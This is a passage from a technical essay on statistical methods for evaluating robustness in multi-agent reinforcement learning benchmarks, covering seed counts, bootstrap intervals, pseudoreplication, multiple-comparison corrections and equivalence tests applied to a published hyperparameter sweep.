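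Agarwal and colleagues tested these methods on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs for each of five algorithms. The median over games was still very uncertain with 50 runs, while the interquartile mean was more precise with far fewer. Bootstrap intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

A robustness benchmark should not report only the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest quarter of scores, where failures appear. If the run that scored 20 had collapsed to −200, the interquartile mean would still be 70. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which would show the collapse.

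Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 samples. This conflicts less than it seems to with the recommendation from Agarwal and colleagues, who pool many tasks. On a single task with five seeds and a standard deviation of 20, a bootstrap interval would be about ±16 instead of ±25 and would contain the true mean roughly 85% of the time. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* prefers the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it needs more data to give tight intervals.

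For cooperative MARL, Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per task, twice as many as in the sweep, along with the interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap. They took the number from Agarwal and colleagues, who based it on single-agent Atari games rather than on a study of how much teams vary. Ten is a reasonable default for making papers comparable, but it does not guarantee enough statistical power to detect a particular difference.

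Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested bootstrap intervals much more strictly. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small environments about 334,000 times each and treated the results as the truth. They then drew samples of 10 to 1,000 seeds and checked how often the intervals for all eight algorithms were correct at once. The intervals became reliable at between 10 and 100 seeds, depending on how the environments were weighted, but those that were reliable at 10 were too wide to separate the algorithms. Jordan and colleagues advise against trusting bootstrap intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

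Part of this large number probably comes from Jordan and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons. They divided the 5% error rate by 112, the number of algorithm–environment pairs, so each end of an interval depended on about two of their 10,000 bootstrap samples. Someone who wants to compare only two settings doesn't need that much precision. But ranking all 34 settings in the sweep is much the same problem as theirs, and five seeds are far too few to do it with confidence.

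Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on benchmarks alone as evidence for an algorithmic idea, but should also run small experiments to find out why it works. For example, counting dead ReLU units before and during a perturbation would test Li and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of Leaky ReLU, and might need far fewer runs than another benchmark ranking.

### More evaluations, more maps and shared seeds

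A cheaper way to reduce noise is to evaluate each trained policy more often, but this has limits. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained one agent with memory and one without in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each, and then tested every final policy three more times. For a fixed set of maps, the variance of the difference between the agents for one seed is

$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{MR}$$

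where $M$ is the number of maps and $R$ is the number of evaluations on each. The first term is the variation between seeds, the second arises because different seeds do well on different maps, and the third is chance during evaluation. Extra evaluations reduce only the third.

Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in success takes 11 seeds per agent, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 43. Evaluating three times instead of once only reduces the 43 seeds to 36. Reveron-Fonseca also tried a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent had learned the task. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds, because replaying the same policies changed the result for 8 of 30 runs. Counting successful runs works well when scores form two distant clusters, but it loses information when many scores are close to the threshold.

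More seeds also cannot replace more maps. With 64 test maps, the memoryless agent's success rate on new maps would be uncertain by about ±7 points even with unlimited seeds. In the sweep, draws of environment parameters correspond to maps. Testing all teams on the same 50 draws would prevent one team from looking better because it got easier conditions, but a claim about conditions in general would need more draws.

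Researchers can sometimes save runs by training both settings with the same seeds and comparing them pair by pair. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired scores and both settings have standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between runs that share a seed would cut the 64 runs per setting to about 32. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) reports measured correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy with or without a basic income. Learning seems to lead to one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which.

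Reveron-Fonseca also paired seeds, but with almost no benefit. The two agents' success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the difference between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 12. The published seed counts imply a standard deviation of about 11.7 for the paired runs, which means the correlation was close to zero. A shared seed cannot give two different kinds of network the same starting weights. In the sweep, pairing is more likely to help in comparing runs with and without PopArt than in comparing networks of different sizes. Pairing takes no extra compute, but a designer should measure the correlation in a pilot before using fewer seeds.

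### Dividing 180 runs between tasks and seeds

Suppose a designer can afford 180 training runs to compare a new setting with the default. With $T$ tasks and $n$ seeds per setting, the average effect over the tasks has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nT}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect across tasks. The first term reflects the choice of tasks, and the second reflects seed noise, with a factor of 2 because both settings vary. The table uses $\tau = 10$ and $\sigma = 20$.

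| Tasks | Seeds per setting | Standard error of the average effect | Standard error for a single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 3.2 | 28.3 |
| 18 | 5 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

Every row has the same product $nT$, so seed noise contributes the same variance to the estimated average effect in each. The standard error of the average therefore differs between rows only because the number of tasks differs. This makes the sweep's 18 × 5 design well suited to testing whether a setting helps in general, but not to deciding what to recommend to the operator of a particular power grid.

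These calculations assume that the tasks are independent draws from the population the designer wants to describe, but the 18 tasks in the sweep come from only four simulators. If half of $\tau^2$ came from differences between simulators, the standard error of the 18-task average would rise from 3.8 to about 5.1. If the designer cares only about the listed tasks, the first term disappears, and the standard error of the average is 3.0 in every row of the table. The stratified bootstrap also treats the tasks as fixed, so its interval doesn't include uncertainty about new tasks.

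The formula always favours more tasks, but preparing a task takes work. If preparation costs as much as $k$ training runs, the most efficient number of seeds is

$$n = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{k}$$

With $\sigma = 20$ and $\tau = 10$, five seeds per task is the best choice when preparing a task takes about as much compute as six runs. A simulator that needs more preparation per task would justify more seeds on fewer tasks.

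### Screening many settings before confirming a few

The sweep gave all 34 settings the same number of runs, including those that were clearly poor. Within the same 3,060 runs, a two-stage design could first train every setting on all 18 tasks with two seeds, which takes 1,224 runs. It could then retrain the default and the four best alternatives with 20 new seeds per task, which takes another 1,800.

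| Design | Standard error of the average effect on these 18 tasks | Standard error for a single task |
|---|---|---|
| Five seeds for every setting | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| First stage, two seeds | 4.7 | 20.0 |
| Second stage, 20 new seeds | 1.5 | 6.3 |

Screening can discard a good setting. If the difference between two settings has a standard error of 4.7 points, a setting that is truly 10 points better will rank below the other about 2% of the time, and one that is 5 points better will do so about 14% of the time. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping more candidates and running fewer seeds on each, and should judge the finalists only on their new scores.

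Screening all settings with two seeds, then running more seeds only for those that pass, suits a benchmark that aims to recommend a few settings. It is less suitable for estimating the effect of every hyperparameter, because the discarded settings keep their noisy two-seed estimates. The screening stage also needs to measure return under perturbations as well as clean return.

Shorter training runs would further reduce the compute needed for the first stage, but they favour settings that learn quickly. Tomilin and colleagues found that ranking algorithms by learning efficiency gave a different order from ranking them by final reward. The area under the learning curve has a similar weakness because it combines learning speed with final performance, although in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment it could detect a 5-point difference with nine seeds instead of 43.

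### What faster simulators change

Simulators that run entirely on a GPU make it practical to run many more seeds. In the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, an ordinary PPO agent can train for 500 million steps on one robot-arm task in 13 minutes on a single H100. At that speed, the 128 runs needed to detect a difference of 10 between two settings would take about 28 GPU hours, compared with 9,600 at the sweep's 75 GPU hours per policy. The tasks are very different, but the gap is large enough to change which experiments are feasible. Small problems may not need a GPU. Reveron-Fonseca completed 188 runs on one laptop processor in about 30 hours.

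Researchers often use the extra speed to train for longer instead of running more seeds. Al Omari and colleagues gave each algorithm three runs of a billion steps each in Craftax, which is the same number of steps as 12 seeds at 250 million each. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports baselines trained for up to a billion steps with five seeds. Long training makes sense when teams are still improving, but with so few seeds, small differences between algorithms remain uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues predicted in 2021 that more computing power was unlikely to solve this problem for the next generation of benchmarks.

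Four of the sweep's 13 perturbations use trained attackers, so each new seed for the team requires training four more attackers, which uses up part of any compute saved. A designer could run the other nine perturbations on all 20 seeds in the second stage and train attackers for only five of those seeds, chosen at random. The results for trained attacks would then be less precise, and the designer should report their smaller number of seeds separately.

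## Statistical tests and what counts as an independent observation

The result of a significance test depends on the number of independent observations. This number is easy to get wrong in a sweep, because each trained team produces many scores, and a researcher can treat them as though each came from a different team.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating related measurements as independent observations. In its example, a network experiment records a million data packets in one run. The packets may describe that run precisely, but they all share one network layout and one seed. The guide advises reducing each independent run to a single number before running any statistical test.

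The right unit also depends on the claim. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, compared two ways of training language-model agents in three environments, with three seeds in each. Their method won all nine comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen once in 512 times. That is a reasonable calculation for a claim about those three environments. For a claim about environments in general, there are only three observations, and three wins out of three would happen by chance one time in eight. (Ma and colleagues also report intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples at more than one level.)

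### What a paired t-test counts

Li and colleagues judge most of their hyperparameter changes with a paired t-test. It takes the difference between the changed setting and the default in each matched pair of scores, and compares the average difference $\bar d$ with its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. The test has $n - 1$ degrees of freedom because $s_d$ is calculated using a mean estimated from the same $n$ differences. Papers print the degrees of freedom in brackets after the $t$.

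Suppose a change improves the scores on five tasks by 4, 6, 1, 9 and 5 points. The mean is 5, $t(4)$ is 3.8, and $p$ is about 0.02. Now suppose someone enters every difference three times. The mean is still 5, but $t(14)$ is 7.2 and $p$ falls to about 0.000005, although there is no new information. Treating scores that are similar but not identical as independent causes the same error to a lesser degree.

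### The observations behind 161 degrees of freedom

For early stopping, Leaky ReLU, parameter sharing and a faster learning rate for the critic, Li and colleagues report $t(161)$, which implies 162 pairs. For GAE, PopArt and the entropy coefficient, which apply only to MAPPO and HAPPO, they report $t(107)$, which implies 108. The simplest products that fit are

$$162 = 18 \text{ tasks} \times 3 \text{ algorithms} \times 3 \text{ scores}, \qquad 108 = 18 \times 2 \times 3$$

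where the three scores are clean return, robustness and resilience. Neither number is a multiple of 5 or 13, so Li and colleagues probably averaged over seeds and perturbations before testing. This is good practice, and it avoids the worst form of pseudoreplication. The paper does not spell out the observations, however, so these products are inferences that a reader should check against the released code.

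Parameter sharing doesn't fit the pattern because the paper's appendix rules it out for HAPPO, which would leave 108 pairs instead of 162. The 54 HAPPO differences may have gone into the test as zeros. In that case the other 108 alone would give a $t$ of about 7.6, compared with the reported 7.01, so the zeros would not have created the result. Alternatively, HAPPO may have run with a shared network, and then a third of the pairs would come from a configuration that the algorithm is not meant to have.

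If the reconstruction is right, each task contributes nine differences to a $t(161)$ test. They are unlikely to be independent. The three scores for one algorithm come from the same five policies, and if a task suits a faster critic, it may well do so for all three algorithms. When each of the groups has $m$ observations and any two in the same group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of observations is

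$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 162 observations in 18 groups of nine and a within-group correlation of 0.6, the denominator is 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.6 = 5.8, so the test has about as much information as 28 independent observations would provide. The correlation is between differences, which may be less closely related than the scores. The 0.6 is an assumption, and an estimate from the sweep's data could replace it.

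The same formula shows roughly how much dependence would weaken each result, because dependence divides $t$ by the square root of the denominator. The last column of the table shows the worst case for dependence within tasks, where all the differences from one task are identical. With 18 independent tasks, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a $t$ of at least 2.11.

| Change from default | Reported $t$ | With correlation 0.6 | With correlation 1 |
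|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's learning rate higher than the actor's | 10.02 | 4.16 | 3.34 |
| GAE off | 7.44 | 3.72 | 3.04 |
| Entropy coefficient raised | 6.64 | 3.32 | 2.71 |
| Parameter sharing on (harmful) | 7.01 | 2.91 | 2.34 |
| Leaky ReLU | 6.31 | 2.62 | 2.10 |
| Early stopping | 6.16 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| PopArt off | 4.84 | 2.42 | 1.98 |

The first four results would remain significant even in the worst case, and the other three would narrowly miss significance. The reported $p$-values are far too small, but most of the sweep's conclusions do not depend on them, which is fairly reassuring. Early stopping needs a separate check on new episodes regardless, because its selection rule favours it by construction.

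The table treats the 18 tasks as independent, although they come from four simulators. If each simulator counted as a single observation, a two-sided sign test would give $p = 0.125$ even if a change helped in all four. No result from four simulators can therefore be significant on that test, which limits what the sweep can establish about simulators it did not include.

### Correlations as observations

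The claim that robustness does not carry over between modalities or agent scopes rests on analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the averages of several groups. For $k$ groups and $N$ observations, it calculates

$$F = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar x_g - \bar x)^2/(k-1)}{\sum_g \sum_i (x_{gi} - \bar x_g)^2/(N-k)}$$

The numerator measures how far the group averages $\bar x_g$ lie from the overall average $\bar x$, and the denominator measures the spread within groups. A large $F$ means that the group averages differ more than we would expect from the spread within groups. The two numbers in brackets after $F$ are $k - 1$ and $N - k$.

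Each observation is a correlation between teams' scores under two types of perturbation. For modality, Li and colleagues report $F(2, 153) = 9.53$ for robustness and 14.51 for resilience. These degrees of freedom imply three groups and 156 observations, but 13 types of perturbation form only 78 pairs. Since 156 is 13 × 12, it fits counting every pair twice, once above the diagonal of the correlation table and once below it.

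If both copies of each pair were in the same group, removing the duplicates would roughly halve $F$. For robustness, $F$ would fall to 4.7 and $p$ would rise from about 0.0001 to 0.012. For resilience, $F$ would fall to 7.1, with $p$ about 0.0015. The difference between modalities would still be significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

The result for agent scope is more fragile. Li and colleagues report $F(1, 142) = 4.36$ for robustness and 7.00 for resilience, and these degrees of freedom imply two groups and 144 observations. Without the environment perturbation, which has no agent scope, the correlation table is 12 × 12, so it yields 144 observations only if the diagonal is included. Each diagonal cell is a perturbation's correlation with itself, which is always 1.

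Those 12 cells would all belong to the group of pairs with the same scope. Suppose the other correlations average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, whether or not the scopes match. The 12 self-correlations, each equal to 1, raise the same-scope average to 0.58, and ANOVA gives $F = 4.6$, with $p$ about 0.03. The self-correlations alone could therefore produce a result as large as the one reported for robustness, even if agent scope made no difference.

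Another reading gives 144 without self-correlations, if each of the 12 perturbations with an agent scope is correlated with the 12 others, including the environment perturbation. The groups would then be the rows for single-agent perturbations and the rows for all-agent ones. A correlation between a single-agent and an all-agent perturbation would appear once in each group, so it could not separate them. The test would show whether one kind of perturbation correlates more strongly with everything else, not whether robustness carries over between the two kinds. This reading also fits the modality test, with 72 observations in each of two groups and 12 in the third. The code should show which values went into which group.

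The 78 correlations that remain after removing duplicates and self-correlations are still not independent. The environment perturbation contributes to 12 of them, so unusual scores under that perturbation would shift all 12.

A permutation test handles this by keeping the correlations as they are and shuffling the labels. To test modality, the designer subtracts the average correlation between modalities from the average within them. They then reassign the labels "observation", "action" and "environment" among the 13 perturbations, moving each perturbation's whole row and column together, and recalculate the gap. There are 6,006 distinct ways to do this. If 60 of them give a gap at least as large as the real one, $p$ is about 0.01.

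For agent scope, the 12 perturbations form six matched pairs, such as random noise in one agent's observations and random noise in everyone's. A permutation test that respects this design swaps labels only within pairs. Six pairs allow only 32 distinct arrangements, so $p$ can't fall below 0.031. The test also treats the measured correlations as fixed. To find out how much they depend on the choice of tasks, the designer would resample the tasks and recalculate the whole table each time.

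### Making the task the unit

The simplest remedy for the hyperparameter tests is to average the results within each task before running the test. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) takes this approach in ordinary classification. It measures how much five kinds of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model, inflate a classifier's score. Eight datasets, three models and five random splits gave 600 paired comparisons, or 120 for each kind of leakage. Sharma averaged each set of 120 down to eight numbers, one per dataset, because models and splits that share a dataset are not separate replications.

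Sharma then calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole datasets 50,000 times. Using test labels to encode categories, which is one kind of leakage, raised the score by 2.42 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 4.89. The interval is wide because the effect was almost 10 points on one dataset and close to zero on another. Treating all 120 comparisons as independent would have hidden much of this uncertainty.

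In the sweep, the same procedure would draw 18 tasks at random with replacement, keep all the scores for each one, and recalculate the average effect. Resampling simulators instead would account for similarities among tasks that share a simulator, but four simulators allow only 35 distinct samples, too few for a trustworthy interval.

A mixed-effects model uses all the observations and estimates their dependence from the data. For the difference $d$ on task $t$, algorithm $a$ and score $m$, a suitable model is

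$$d_{tam} = \beta_m + u_t + v_{ta} + e_{tam}$$

The fixed effect $\beta_m$ is the average effect of the change on score $m$. The random effect $u_t$ lets the effect vary between tasks, $v_{ta}$ lets it vary between algorithms on the same task, and $e_{tam}$ is the residual. If the differences from the same task are correlated, the model estimates a larger variance for $u_t$ and a wider interval for $\beta_m$.

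Researchers have used mixed models for related problems. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposes a hierarchy of effects for the model, optimiser, hyperparameters, seed and rerun, to show which of them a difference comes from. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) compares methods for choosing hyperparameters, with the method as a fixed effect and the benchmark as a random effect. Its example also showed that the comparison should allow for an interaction with the computing budget. A mixed model is more flexible than averaging, but it relies on more assumptions and can't estimate the variation between simulators well from only four.

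Estimating a separate $\beta_m$ for each score also avoids a weakness of the pooled tests, which can hide a decline in one score behind gains in the others. Suppose a change raises clean return and resilience by 20% each and lowers robustness by 5%. The average effect on the three scores is strongly positive, so a pooled test could easily be significant even though the change makes teams less robust. To claim that a change improves all three scores, a paper needs to show a significant improvement in each one.

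### Many tests at once

Li and colleagues tried 28 alternatives to their defaults. Testing each on three scores would take 84 tests. If no alternative had any effect, about four of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists uncorrected multiple comparisons and violated independence among the problems that distort claims of significance.

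The crudest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as Jordan and colleagues did. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm but rejects null hypotheses more readily. It multiplies the smallest $p$-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05.

Sharma used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones, and corrected the results with Holm's method. The encoding leak raised the score on all eight datasets. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all eight would be positive is 1/256, so $p$ is 0.0039. Holm's method multiplies this by five, which gives Sharma's corrected value of 0.0195. Eight datasets were enough for a significant result because the effect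 was consistent.

Applying Holm's method to the seven tests in the table, with a correlation of 0.6, gives these results:

| Change from default | $p$ before correction | $p$ after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.005 |
| GAE | 0.0017 | 0.010 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Parameter sharing | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| Early stopping | 0.020 | 0.054 |
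| PopArt | 0.027 | 0.054 |

The four changes that pass are the same four that pass in the worst case for dependence. But if Li and colleagues picked these seven changes after looking at the effects of all 28, the correction should cover all 28. Then only the critic's learning rate would pass comfortably. GAE would pass narrowly at 0.046, and the entropy coefficient would fail at about 0.11.

All of these comparisons also use the same default runs. If the five default seeds were unlucky on a task, every alternative would look good there. When seed noise is equal in all settings, the errors in any two comparisons with the default have a correlation of 0.5. Holm's method remains valid under this kind of dependence, but seven significant results are weaker evidence than they would be with seven separate sets of default runs. Training extra default seeds is an efficient use of compute because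 it improves every comparison.

### Significance and size

A small $p$-value shows that an effect is unlikely to be zero, not that it is large. With 10,000 runs per group, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations has a $p$-value of about 0.0004. With five runs per group, a difference 30 times larger (1.5 standard deviations) has a $p$-value of about 0.045.

Dividing $t$ from a paired test by the square root of the number of pairs gives the effect size. For Leaky ReLU this is 0.50, so the average improvement was half the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, Leaky ReLU made the score worse in about 31% of pairs. The corresponding estimates are about 22% for the critic's learning rate, which had the strongest result, and 32% for switching off PopArt. These estimates do not require the differences to be independent. They suggest that "usually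 helps" is a better description than "consistently helps", at least for a single task, algorithm and score.

The same distinction applies to Li and colleagues' finding that hyperparameters have a stronger effect than algorithms on 9 of the 18 tasks. They base it on a two-way ANOVA, which can separate the variation in scores due to the hyperparameter setting, the algorithm, and their interaction. They report $p < 0.001$ without degrees of freedom. The ordinary $F$-test for each factor checks whether that factor has any effect, so a smaller $p$-value for hyperparameters would not show that their effect is larger. Showing that requires comparing the sizes of the two effects directly.

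Such a comparison of the gaps between best and worst depends on how many options each factor had. There were 23 hyperparameter settings for MAPPO but only three algorithms. Suppose the scores of settings and algorithms come from the same normal distribution, so that neither factor matters more. The gap between best and worst would on average be 3.9 standard deviations for the 23 settings and 1.7 for the three algorithms, so hyperparameters would appear to matter more than twice as much.

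The options for each factor also need to differ by comparable amounts. The learning rates in the sweep cover a hundredfold range, while MAPPO and HAPPO are closely related, so adding QMIX or independent learning might increase the effect of algorithm choice. Some hyperparameters exist only for certain algorithms, so the design is incomplete, and a two-way ANOVA can compare only the settings that the algorithms share.

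A designer could compare equal numbers of settings and algorithms without any new training by repeatedly drawing three settings at random and measuring the spread of their scores. The average spread can then be compared with the spread across the three algorithms. The designer could also estimate the variance of each factor, but three algorithms provide very little information about how much algorithms vary in general. If algorithm scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

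It is still plausible that tuning can matter as much as changing the algorithm, and the comparisons of MAPPO and QMIX on StarCraft support this. The sweep's count of 9 tasks out of 18 describes only these 15 hyperparameters and three algorithms.

### When a difference is not significant

Li and colleagues found no significant differences between the algorithms in overall robustness and resilience, and they describe the algorithms as similar. But the result could also be due to noisy data, since a test on one task with five seeds will usually miss a moderate difference.

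An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two methods are equal. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least this large:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta$$

The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether $\Delta$ is above $-\delta$ and the other whether it is below $\delta$, and researchers can claim equivalence only if both succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because both must succeed. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval together with the margin, so that readers who prefer a different margin can judge equivalence for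 themselves.

A small experiment provides little evidence that two methods perform equally well, even when their scores are close. The estimate of 12 runs came from a comparison with two runs per method. The methods' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.006, which is within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave $p = 0.33$. With noise like that in the four runs, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, however similar the methods were.

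Five seeds on a single task have the same problem. With a standard deviation of 20, the 90% interval for the difference between two algorithms typically extends about 24 points either side of the estimate, so even a measured difference of zero would not establish equivalence within 20 points. Averaging over all 18 tasks shrinks the interval to about ±5 points for a claim about those tasks only. A measured difference of 2 would then give an interval from −3 to 7, which would establish equivalence within 10 points but not within 5.

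A statistically non-significant result can be good evidence that a difference is close to zero. Sharma found that calculating the data's mean and spread from the whole dataset, instead of the training part alone, changed the score by −0.01 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.03. Sharma did not set a margin in advance, but the interval is narrow enough that anyone who considers half a point unimportant can conclude that the effect was negligible on average for datasets like these. The lack of significance alone would not justify this conclusion.

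For the three algorithms in the sweep, even a narrow interval around zero could mislead. MADDPG withstood action perturbations better than MAPPO and HAPPO but observation perturbations worse. If it led by 10 points under the six action perturbations and trailed by 10 under the six observation perturbations, the average difference over those 12 would be zero. That zero would result from the benchmark's even split between the two modalities, and an operator whose sensors fail more often than its motors would still have good reason to prefer MAPPO. Equivalence tests should therefore cover each modality separately, with a margin for each.
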